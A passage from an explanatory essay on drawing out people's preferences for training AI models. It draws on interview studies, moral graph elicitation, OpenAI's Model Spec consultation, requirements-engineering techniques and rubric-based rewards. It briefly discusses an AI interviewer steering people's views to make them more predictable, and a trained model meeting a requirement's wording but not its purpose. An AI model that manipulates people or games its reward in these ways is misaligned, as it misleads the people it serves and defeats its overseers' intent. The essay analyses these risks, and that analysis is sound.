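Suppose the system tells Joan that she seems to judge summaries by completeness, and asks whether length matters too. The question helps her if it reminds her of patients who gave up after the first page, but it steers her if she starts considering length only because the system brought it up confidently. In both cases she will say that length matters, and she may sincerely believe it. Telling her that she seems to judge by completeness could also influence her, just as people who believed they had chosen a face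 were more likely to choose it later.

The gain from reflection is harder to interpret because participants judged the test cases after the dialogue. If the dialogue had changed someone's definition of respect, the system with a record of that change had an advantage over the one without it. Some of the 9-point gain could therefore come from predicting views that the dialogue had produced. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since only seven of the 21 participants went back to revise their answers. In the car study only one of nine did, and the gain was at least as large.

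Li and colleagues looked for steering more directly by comparing the test answers of people whom a language model had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. The share who said yes to each test case was about the same in both groups, and the researchers concluded that the interviews hadn't shifted people's preferences.

That is reassuring about large shifts in one direction, but the test could have missed smaller ones. In the moral reasoning task, 91 people had interviews and 30 wrote paragraphs. With groups that small, chance often produces a gap of 10 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. The comparison would also miss shifts if the interviewer pushed as many people towards yes as towards no. GPT-4 only asked questions in this study and didn't tell people what their values seemed to be, so the result is weak evidence about systems that do.

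Accurate predictions don't rule out steering either. If an interviewer persuades every nurse that the shortest draft is always best, a model can predict their choices almost perfectly. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on how machine learning systems can shift people's behaviour to make it easier to predict. They only prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but a developer who trained an interviewer to predict people's choices as accurately as possible would also reward it for making those choices more predictable.

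Leaving people alone with a blank text box also affects what they say, because it favours whatever comes to mind first. The person who wrote that addresses end in .com or co.uk described his own view wrongly even though no interviewer had misled him. If Fischhoff is right that people often have to work out what their basic values imply for a new question, they may not have a finished preference for an interviewer to disturb. The developer then needs to know whether a different interviewer would have led to a different result.

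He can test this by using two interviewers that differ in one respect. Suppose 100 nurses talk to a model that brings up brevity first, and another 100 to a model that brings up completeness first. Afterwards, 64% of the first group and 48% of the second choose the half-page draft. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the order of the topics almost certainly influenced the nurses. If both groups had ended up near 56%, the developer could be more confident that the conversations had helped nurses weigh the two qualities. He should also ask the nurses again a month later, without an interviewer, to see whether the gap lasts. Neither Li and colleagues nor Blair and colleagues ran such a comparison.

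The researchers used milder safeguards instead. Blair and colleagues let people reject the system's suggestions and revise their earlier answers. Li and colleagues told participants to follow their intuition on the test cases even when it contradicted what they had said in the interview, but couldn't check whether participants did so.

Steering matters more in larger interview studies. A human interviewer who habitually asks about length affects only the few dozen people she talks to, and her colleagues' habits may balance hers, but a single AI interviewer brings the same habits to every conversation. This applies both to Anthropic's large interview studies of 2025 and 2026, in which an AI system asked the questions, and to a hospital that uses one model to interview all its nurses.

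### Asking which value is wiser

An interview may produce a clear account of what one person wants, but a developer still has to combine it with everyone else's. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes moral graph elicitation, a method for both drawing out what each person wants and combining the results. OpenAI supported the work through a programme on democratic input to AI.

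For this method, Klingefjord and colleagues follow the philosopher Charles Taylor and define values more narrowly than people usually do, as criteria people use in choices that matter to them for more than practical reasons. If you are choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend, you want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only quietness counts as a value here, because it reflects something you cherish.

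A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews each participant about what an AI system should consider when it answers a difficult question. People tend to reply with slogans or rules, such as "Abortion is murder". To find the value behind such a reply, the chatbot can ask what they pay attention to when they make a similar choice, what good thing the rule protects, when they lived by that value themselves, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to.

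The chatbot then turns the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to look for, and the participant can edit the card. This helps when people use one word for different things. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all come from someone who says she values honesty. One is about matching claims to the evidence, another is about preventing misunderstandings, and the third is about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

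Next, the method asks people to compare values. One connection in the resulting graph shows how this works.

1. One card favours giving a user a list of diverse viewpoints. Another favours helping the user put her own understanding into words.
2. GPT-4 identifies the two as possible versions of the same concern, and works out what they have in common and what the second makes clearer.
3. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from the first value to the second.
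4. Participants read the story and the two cards and say whether the person became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure.
5. A majority says yes, so the graph gets an arrow from the first card to the second, with a label for the situation in which it applies.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

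Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the formula Google's founders devised to rank web pages, to find the leading values. A card scores well if arrows point to it from cards that also score well. For example, nurses might judge that "give him every result" is less wise than "give him the results he will act on", which is in turn less wise than "make sure he can explain what to do". Counting arrows would give a tie between the last two cards, since each has one arrow pointing to it. With the usual settings, PageRank gives the three cards scores of about 18%, 34% and 47%, so "make sure he can explain what to do" comes first.

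Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions, asked by a Christian girl about having an abortion, by a parent about a son who won't do his homework, or by a user about the weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

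About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph, even though most values didn't rank at the top. Those who began with ideological statements were as satisfied as everyone else. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two consultations on Pol.is, an online platform where people write statements and vote on each other's. Participants in those consultations gave lower ratings on every comparable question.

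Approval is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of Wu's workers didn't object to swapped answers, so people may also accept a well-written card that only roughly matches their view. Participants endorsed 38.2% of cards written for their own question and 38.3% of those written for other questions. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if people judged the cards mainly by how appealing they sounded.

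They also tested whether the graph brings out relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of these conversations. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging for a method that doesn't choose its experts in advance, but it rests on a single value.

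The stories are the part of the process most likely to steer participants. GPT-4 writes them to make the change from one value to another seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judge whether it is. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants and that nobody has measured by how much.

A developer could measure how much the stories persuade people by having the model write each one in both directions. Half of the participants would read about a nurse who stops listing every result and learns to list only those the patient will act on. The other half would read about a nurse who makes the opposite change. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say that the nurse became wiser, people are judging the values. If the figures are 80% and 70%, the stories are persuading them, and a developer who had tested only one direction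 would have added an arrow to the graph anyway.

In the 2024 study, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 look up the leading cards during a conversation and follow them, but they did not train a model. Their test shows that the cards can guide an answer, but not that users would prefer the result. Some conflicts may also have no wiser value that both sides accept. The graph cannot settle those, and they suggest using separate models for different groups or holding an ordinary vote.

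### Consulting the public on a model's rules

Developers have also asked the public about the rules that apply to everyone who uses a model. In 2023, Anthropic collected proposed principles from the public through Pol.is. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the results for being vague or hard to interpret. The statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People who vote for the second statement may disagree about what the right thing is.

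OpenAI asked about specific cases instead. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (early 2025) mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a larger attempt to connect public views to the rules, again with about 1,000 people. About a third of them lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. All could read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

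Participants saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, each with four answers. Three answers represented different realistic opinions on how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria OpenAI had written, and added their own. They did this without reading the Model Spec. Because three answers were designed to differ in opinion, the set avoids some of the sameness that Zhang and colleagues found in models' answers. Adding criteria lets people mention something that all four answers lack.

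To compare people's rankings with the rules in its Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to those rules. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is an uncertain measure of support for the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because of that training. OpenAI could check by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence that people support the rules.

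OpenAI then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the ranker closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response when there are many participants.

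OpenAI announced that it would include some of the proposals in the next version of the Model Spec, and it postponed or rejected others. It treated a proposal as a clarification if OpenAI had already intended what participants wanted but had worded the Model Spec ambiguously, and as a change of principle if participants wanted something else. The higher a rule ranks in OpenAI's hierarchy of rules, the less likely the company is to change it in response to public input.

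A company can reasonably decline to adopt everything that participants prefer. Someone who ranks four answers to one political question isn't thinking about what would happen if a campaign used the same feature to send personalised messages to millions of voters. OpenAI's reviewers considered such risks, along with safety policy and product plans. But the company also chose the prompts, wrote the criteria that people scored, interpreted their answers and decided which proposals to accept.

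OpenAI didn't show the final proposals to the people whose answers had inspired them, and it lists this as a limitation. Requirements engineers would call that a missing validation step. A participant who ranked a blunt political answer last may have disliked its tone, but her ranking could have counted in favour of a stricter rule on content. OpenAI could have caught such a misreading by sending her the proposed wording and two or three answers that follow it.

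OpenAI has since tried to learn more about why people choose as they do. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset that pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers, so that others can examine why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to build them, and showed differences in behaviour between GPT-5 models. These results test whether the criteria capture people's preferences, not whether OpenAI changes its models to match them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

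OpenAI also concedes that participants judged each case in isolation, and that better methods would give them more context and more time to weigh one principle against another. Interviews can provide both, but they take time. Klingefjord and colleagues' 500 participants spent 15 minutes each, or about 125 hours in total, on three questions. OpenAI's participants could rank answers to as many as 20 prompts each, so a consultation that interviewed people about every rule would have to cover far fewer rules or pay for far more of their time. A developer could reserve interviews for topics where people's rankings conflict with the rules, such as political content, and use rankings alone where nearly everyone agrees.

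## Techniques from software requirements practice

Even a good interviewer depends on what people can put into words. Requirements engineers have techniques for people who can't say what they want, but often don't use them. Carrizo, Dieste and Juristo report in *Systematizing requirements elicitation technique selection* that analysts very often rely on interviews alone, although they probably know several other methods. Hickey and Davis report in *Elicitation Technique Selection* that less experienced analysts often pick a technique because it is the only one they know or because it worked last time. AI developers who use pairwise comparisons for every question may have similar reasons.

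It makes sense to choose a technique by the difficulty it addresses. A nurse who has never thought of a second summary needs different help from one who can't explain why a draft "reads well".

### Showing and watching

A prototype is an early, often rough version of a system. It lets the nurse react to something she would never have asked for, such as a separate summary for the family doctor. The developer doesn't need working software for this. He can write both summaries by hand for the man with heart failure and ask her to go through the discharge using them. She may say that the patient's page will end up on his fridge, and then wonder whether it should include his diagnosis, which neither of them would have raised in an interview about summaries.

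*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) lists two drawbacks of prototypes: people may mistake them for the finished product, and they can settle design decisions too early. If the mock-up has bullet points, the nurse may spend the session discussing that format. Showing her two rough versions with different content makes this less likely.

A developer can prototype a language model's behaviour within minutes by putting draft rules into a prompt and seeing how the model responds. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) describes workshops in which experts wrote rules for a model but had no chance to talk to a model that followed them, so they had to assume what effect their wording would have. *PolicyPad* (2025) develops policy prototyping into a procedure in which a group of experts reviews realistic scenarios and drafts a policy together.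 A list of broad questions, such as whether the policy reflects real practice in their field, keeps them from arguing over wording. These rough policies have yet to be turned into finished ones, so it is an open question whether models that follow them serve people better.

A scenario is a short account of someone using the system in a particular situation. For example, it is Sunday evening, the man has gained two kilos since Friday, and his daughter has the summary and must decide what to do. A nurse who reads Draft P with this scenario in mind will probably notice that the draft doesn't mention weight. In the 2024 workshops, too, experts raised subtler points when they discussed sample requests from users. But a scenario only reveals needs relevant to its story, and somebody has to think of that story. The developer could base scenarios on the ward's record of phone calls.

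He could also watch the nurse at work. Carrizo and colleagues describe an approach by Beyer and Holtzblatt in which the analyst acts as the client's apprentice. The client knows her job well but may not be good at teaching it, and watching her reveals details she would struggle to describe. The developer might see the nurse circle the dose in red pen and write the ward's phone number at the top of every summary. She has never mentioned these habits because she doesn't think of them as part of the summary.

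Observation shows only what people do now. No nurse hands out two summaries today, so a developer could watch for a month without thinking of it. People may also work differently when watched. For a system already in use, the developer could instead record how nurses correct its drafts before handing them over. Each correction would show something the nurses need without their having to describe it.

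### Finding the standard behind a choice

Laddering is an interview technique in which the analyst keeps asking why something matters. The developer might use it to find out why the nurse prefers Summary A.

1. Why do you prefer A? "The dose is at the top."
2. Why does that matter? "He'll only read the first few lines."
3. Why does that matter? "He has to take the right amount tonight."
4. Why does that matter? "Otherwise he'll fill up with water again and be back here in a week."

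The answers to the why-questions lead from a feature of the draft to its consequences, and then to a purpose. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) says the interviewer stops asking why when the answers reach a value or just a goal. Knowing the purpose is useful because it suggests other ways to achieve it. If the purpose is for the man to take the right dose tonight, the nurse could also write the dose on the pill box. Knowing the purpose also makes it clear that a summary without the blood test defeats it.

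*LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from medical software. A user complains that a dashboard table doesn't show the right data. The underlying requirement is to add height, weight and body mass index, and the underlying value is meeting the care targets needed for billing. A nurse might want the same columns for a different reason, and the two would disagree about a column that mattered for patients but not for billing.

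Asking why repeatedly also pressures people to produce reasons. The workers in Wu's experiment often gave sensible reasons for answers they hadn't chosen, so the developer should test what the nurse tells him. If she prefers A because of where the dose appears, she should like B much better once he moves the dose to the top. If she doesn't, something else about A matters to her.

Aithal and colleagues use language models to conduct laddering interviews about the usability of software, and an earlier chatbot, LadderChat, conducted them about smartwatches. Both were built to collect feedback on products. A natural next step is to use such interviews to explain annotators' choices, which neither project has tested. The study of AI-generated code is a registered report, a plan published before the research is done. Its researchers intend to apply laddering to software professionals' judgements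 and have the professionals rank the resulting chains by relevance.

The repertory grid uses comparisons instead of why-questions. As *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) explains, the analyst shows a person three examples and asks for a quality "that makes two of the elements alike and discriminates them from the third". Each answer becomes a scale, such as one from "easy to use" to "hard to use". The person rates every example on each scale, usually from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. The analyst needs at least four examples to make more than one set of three.

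Suppose the nurse says she dislikes long summaries. The developer shows her four drafts for the same patient, three at a time. She says that Drafts 1 and 2 tell the patient what to do, while Draft 3 tells him what the ward did. Drafts 1 and 3 are short, and Draft 4 is long. Drafts 2 and 4 would be enough for his doctor, but Draft 3 wouldn't. She rates all four drafts on scales based on these three differences, then rates how willing she would be to give each one to the patient.

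| Scale (7 to 1) | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Total difference from last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what to do – says what we did | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Short – long | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Enough for his doctor – not enough | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Would hand it over – would not | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | |

The last column adds up the differences between her ratings on each scale and her ratings for willingness to hand the draft over. The total is 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 for the first scale and 1 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 11 for length. Reversing the length scale, so that 7 means long, also gives 11. So although she complained about length, she seems to judge drafts by whether they tell the patient what to do. The long drafts she had seen before may have been full of results.

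Four drafts are too few to prove this, but they give the developer a hypothesis to test with more. He can't simply average the grids of several nurses, because each nurse makes up her own scales. Like a pairwise comparison, a grid is unlikely to reveal something missing from every draft, such as the weighing instruction.

### Turning "clear" into a test

Once the nurse has named a quality, others have to understand it as she does, so analysts keep a glossary of the client's terms. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development* recommends starting the glossary at the beginning of a project and attaching it to the requirements. The hospital's glossary would define "stable" on this ward as no change in treatment for 24 hours. If doctors and nurses use the word differently, the glossary should give both meanings, because choosing one would hide the difference.

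In *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Dieste, Lopez and Ramos found that different studies of elicitation used different names for the same technique. Marketing researchers, for instance, called an interview "free elicitation". The earlier review had no glossary, so the three researchers had to reread its 26 publications to work out which results belonged together.

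To check something a glossary can't settle, such as whether a draft is clear, analysts write a fit criterion, which is a test that shows whether a system meets a requirement. "The summary should be clear" could become "After one reading, nine patients in ten can say what dose to take tonight and when their blood test is." This measures what the nurse cares about, but somebody has to question patients. Anyone can check a simpler criterion, such as "The dose is in the first three lines", by looking at the page, but a draft can meet it and still be confusing.

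The developer can test the criterion before he relies on it by having two nurses mark the same 50 drafts independently. If they agree on 33 drafts when asked "Is it clear?" and on 49 when asked about the first three lines, the new wording has removed most of the ambiguity. He should then compare a few drafts that pass with a few that fail, to check that patients understand the passing drafts better.

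### Conflicts, reasons and revisions

The nurse wants a half-page summary, and the family doctor wants every result. If both compare drafts and the developer pools their choices, he may end up with a one-page summary that suits neither. Requirements engineers keep such viewpoints separate at first. Christel and Kang describe a procedure by Rzepka in which the analyst identifies everyone concerned, collects a wish list from each, and removes the contradictions within each list before combining the lists and dealing with conflicts between them. Comparing the two separate lists would make it easy to see that the nurse and the doctor want different documents.

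Some conflicts are harder to resolve. The nurse wants the patient's daughter, who fills his pill box, to know what each drug is for. But the nurse also believes that nobody should learn more about a patient than they need to, and a drug's purpose can reveal a diagnosis. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) turn values into precise rules so that software can detect such conflicts before anyone builds the system, though people still have to resolve them. The researchers applied the method to a network of body-worn medical sensors, which shows that it is feasible but not that it leads to better systems.

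Analysts also record who asked for each requirement and why. Zowghi and Coulin list sources, priorities and reasons among the usual results of elicitation. The hospital's entry for blood tests might record that a nurse and a family doctor asked for the date because patients had missed kidney checks. If the laboratory starts texting patients their appointments, the developer will know whom to ask whether the requirement still matters. A dataset of clicks doesn't include these sources and reasons, so the developer can't tell which clicks the text messages have made obsolete.

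Before building anything, the analyst reads the requirements back to the people who gave them. OpenAI skipped this step when it drew proposals from people's rankings. An example often works better than a restatement. If the nurse has complained that B is "too long", the developer can show her a half-page version with the dose in the last line and ask whether that solves the problem. She will say no, and he will learn that her complaint was about where the dose appeared. Checking requirements this way seems easy to teach. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues summarise a study of 43 people who practised interviews and reviewed their own mistakes. The participants improved a lot where the remedy was a definite action, such as summarising at the end, and less in how they behaved towards the client.

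People's criteria drift as they see more outputs, so requirements need scheduled revision. After every hundred drafts, the nurses could reread the list and correct any earlier answers they no longer agree with. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) proposes treating a machine-learning system's failures both as defects to repair and as evidence for revising its requirements. It leaves language models to future work, so the approach is untested on them.

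A system can also stop meeting a requirement when nothing on the ward has changed. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 on requirements that were either stated in the prompt or left out. When the model changed, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. These models date from 2024, but the problem would arise with any supplier that replaces its models. A hospital might get the weighing instruction for months because the model happens to include it, then lose it when the model is updated. If the instruction is on the list, somebody can put it in the prompt and check for it after each update.

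### What experiments on the techniques found

According to a Savant Institute figure that Christel and Kang repeat second-hand, poor communication causes 56% of errors. The figure doesn't show which techniques prevent these errors. To find out, researchers have to compare the techniques in experiments.

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviewed experiments on techniques for eliciting requirements. Interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. The analyst's experience didn't appear to matter, and intermediate representations of the requirements, such as diagrams, had no significant benefit. Davis and colleagues call these findings preliminary because the studies had generally not been replicated.

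Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, found little evidence. Of 564 publications, they could use only 26, which contained 30 studies. These studies tested 43 techniques on 50 measures and gave 100 results, so most of the 2,150 possible combinations of technique and measure were untested. The review's 17 findings all concern interviews, laddering, sorting and protocol analysis, in which people think aloud while they work. None covers prototypes, scenarios or observation, the techniques for finding needs that people haven't thought of.

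The update by Dieste and colleagues added 13 studies. These are some of its results:

| Finding | Studies for | Studies that found no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Laddering gathers fuller information than sorting | 2 | 1 |
| Unstructured interviews are more efficient than scaling | 2 | 0 |
| Unstructured interviews are easier to apply than laddering | 2 | 0 |
| Unstructured interviews are easier to apply than scaling | 2 | 0 |

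In scaling techniques, people place things on scales, as in the second half of a repertory grid. Dieste and colleagues rank interviews first overall, with laddering close behind. This ranking supports asking annotators questions and gives some support to asking them why.

The support for these findings is weak. The studies were too different to combine statistically, so the researchers counted how many favored each technique, which doesn't show how much better one technique is. They also had to treat similar techniques as the same one. Only three of the nine publications in the update contributed to the findings, and those appeared in a wood-science journal, a marketing journal and the proceedings of a 1988 conference on AI. The reviews share researchers and rely largely on the same 30 studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. The studies measured the elicitation session itself,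 such as how much information it yielded and how long it took, so they don't show whether a technique leads to a better system.

An experiment whose informants had little experience tended to find no difference between techniques where other experiments did. This is a single study, but the result makes sense because no technique can draw out knowledge a person doesn't have. In annotation, laddering may therefore be useful with a nurse but produce only guesses from a contract worker who has never been on a ward.

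Aranda and colleagues tested the finding about experience more thoroughly, in 12 quasi-experiments (experiments without random assignment) with 124 analysts. They counted how many items each analyst correctly elicited in an open interview. When the subject was unfamiliar, no kind of experience made a difference. When it was familiar, interview experience helped, but years of professional experience had a moderate negative effect. Aranda and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 30 people, in which novices using structured interviews got better results than experienced analysts using unstructured ones.

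### Language models as requirements interviewers

If a list of questions can make up for inexperience, a language model with suitable instructions might too. *LLMREI* (2025) tested a chatbot in 33 simulated interviews with clients. The chatbot made about as many errors as human interviewers, drew out a large share of the requirements and adapted its questions to the client's answers. In a simulation, someone has to decide beforehand what the client knows, which makes it possible to count what the chatbot missed. But the test leaves out clients who have never thought about their needs or are afraid of their managers.

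A model can also help a human interviewer. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025), GPT-4o wrote better follow-up questions than humans did when its prompt included a list of common interviewer mistakes. In the hospital, such a list might include accepting a vague word without asking what it means. If the nurse says the summary must be "complete", the model could suggest asking what was missing from the last incomplete one.

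Other researchers use models after the interview. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) presents LENS, a tool that searches transcripts for requirements that people stated or only implied. On 12 interviews about cybersecurity work, it scored 84.4% on stated requirements, by a measure that penalises both omissions and false finds. Experts thought that 75% of the implied ones it found could usefully automate work or save time. However, they were judging ready-made suggestions, and a sensible suggestion is easy to approve. Continued use of the features a year later would be stronger evidence.

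*ReqElicitGym* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly evaluated requirements that a model produced in a single step, not how well it interviewed over many turns. The one closely related study it found covered two scenarios and relied on people's subjective assessments. *ReqElicitGym* provides a common environment for testing interviewers. None of these studies trains an assistant on the interview results, so they don't show whether better interviews lead to a better-behaved model.

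### Rubrics as fit criteria for training

The requirements idea that AI developers have adopted most directly is the fit criterion. They call a list of such criteria a rubric. A model or a person checks an answer against each item, and the developer uses the result as a reward in training. The simplest method adds up the points for the items an answer meets and divides by the total. Here is a rubric for discharge summaries, applied to the nurse's first two drafts on the assumption that neither mentions weighing:

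| Item | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new dose is in the first three lines | 3 | Yes | No |
| It gives the date and purpose of each test due within 30 days | 3 | No | Yes |
| It says when to weigh himself and when to phone | 3 | No | No |
| It fits on one page | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The rubric ranks A above B, as the nurse did, but it also shows that both drafts are poor and what each one lacks, which her click did not record. The points are a judgement about what matters. If the blood test were worth 5 points instead of 3, A would score 4/12, or 0.33, and B would score 5/12, or 0.42, so B would rank first. Somebody has to choose the points, and the nurses may find that as hard as choosing between the drafts.

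In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics written for each question. Their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, than models trained on an AI judge's overall ratings. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would turn a score of 0.30 into 0.39. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, which may favour a model trained that way. The comparison did not include models trained on people's choices between answers.

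Others have extended the approach. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also describes rubrics that experts wrote for complicated instructions, which were used to train models with 4 to 235 billion parameters.

The quality of a rubric depends heavily on who writes it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse one might look better, for example because it is longer. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each task without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor the items to them. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The items covered needs that the instruction only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

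AI judges picked the better answer about 58% of the time when they wrote their own rubrics, and were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics. The models could check explicit instructions but tended to miss implied ones, and having them generate more rubrics helped little. The judges included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, and today's best models may do better. Still, a developer who lets a model write the rubric may miss the implied items, which are the ones most like the weighing instruction that a nurse finds too obvious to mention.

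People are poor judges of whether a rubric is good, because they tend to approve any reasonable list. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own rubrics for the same questions. These averaged 10.7 items, and any two differed by 3.6 items on average. Yet the annotators found every automatically written rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable. *RubricBench* uses a better test, which measures whether a rubric leads judges to the better answer.

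There is also evidence against rubrics, from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Practising lawyers scored answers against rubrics that legal experts had written for each task, and also compared answers in pairs.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
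|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |

A correlation of 1 means the order was exactly as intended, and 0 means no relation. The comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap in the second row looks much larger than the gap in the third because small advantages add up over many comparisons. Each pair of quality levels had about 17 comparisons. A majority of 17 judges is right 93% of the time if each judge is independently right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time if each is right 54.2% of the time.

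Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics can miss qualities the writer didn't anticipate, including ones that experienced people recognise but can't easily list, which would explain the result. But the study counted an answer as "better" if its prompt was meant to make it better. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences between answers realistic, but if the prompts mainly changed polish and structure, a rubric about legal substance might have correctly excluded those differences. The study also measured how well people judge, and did not train a model on either kind of judgement.

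Developers can collect comparisons first and work out the criteria afterwards. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did this for long research reports, using 5,651 comparisons, each judged by three experts. The learned rubrics predicted the preferred report 65.7% of the time. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, which the researchers treat as a practical upper limit. The limit may be higher, because a model that predicts the majority's choice could in principle beat 71.4%. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of comparisons, so if the rest split two to one, the average expert sided with the majority about 86% of the time, counting their own vote.

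In the hospital, the developer could look for pairs where the nurses' choices contradict the rubric. If the nurses keep preferring drafts that score badly, he can use laddering or a repertory grid to find out what the rubric is missing. He should add an item only if the nurses confirm it after he reads it back to them, because a rubric learned from clicks will also include any habit they have of choosing longer drafts.

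### Where the analogy fails

These techniques are less widely applicable than the hospital example suggests. The hospital is a known client that can describe its purpose and refuse to buy the system, so the developer has to listen. He can also bring the nurse and the family doctor together to negotiate when they disagree. The developer of a general assistant has no such client. Annotators can't reject the finished model, and although users can stop using it, the developer may not learn why.

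This difference is partly one of degree. Requirements engineers also work on mass-market products, where, as Zowghi and Coulin note, the problem is often too many requests. But buyers of accounting software all use it to do accounts, while people use the same AI assistant to draft a contract and to talk about a death in the family, so nobody can list every relevant viewpoint.

People also can't write fit criteria for situations that nobody has foreseen. "Tell heart failure patients to weigh themselves every morning" is a good rule, but it fails for a patient who can't stand on a scale. A nurse would see the exception at once because she knows what the rule is for. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, describes values as highly sensitive to context and hard to express, and concludes that alignment has to be repeated as the context changes. It also warns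 that dealing with AI systems may move people away from their own ideals.

A third difference is how the system acquires its behaviour. If every summary must list upcoming tests, a programmer can write code that copies them from the hospital's records every time. Rewarding a language model for listing them during training only makes it more likely to do so. If it succeeds in 98% of cases and the hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year, 200 of them go home without their test dates. The requirement therefore has to state an acceptable failure rate, and testing it takes many drafts. Even if 300 randomly chosen drafts all list the tests, the true failure rate could be about 1%, since a system that fails that often would pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

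Training can also produce a model that meets the wording of a requirement but not its purpose. A model rewarded for giving the date of each test might put all the dates in a dense line at the bottom, where the patient won't read them. Human contractors sometimes do the minimum too, but the client can point to the recorded reason for the requirement and send the work back. A model's developer can add a requirement about where the dates appear, train the model again, and check for other loopholes.

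For these reasons, the techniques transfer best to systems with a narrow purpose and users whom the developer can meet. A company that builds a general assistant can use them on parts of its work. It could observe how nurses use the assistant, or read a proposed rule about medical advice back to the patients who asked for it. But the company will still depend on what the model has generalised from examples when users make requests that nobody anticipated, and those examples include comparisons by people who couldn't have explained their choices.

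## Whether to train on stated preferences at all

People have so much trouble stating their preferences that developers might do better not to train on their statements at all. The argument for stopping goes like this:

1. People often state their preferences unreliably.
2. A system trained on unreliable statements will miss what people want.
3. Some other basis for training would miss less of it.
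4. Therefore, developers should train on that other basis instead.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the third step, which is easy to leave out. For example, a patient whose bathroom scale is sometimes off by a kilo should keep using it until he has a better one.

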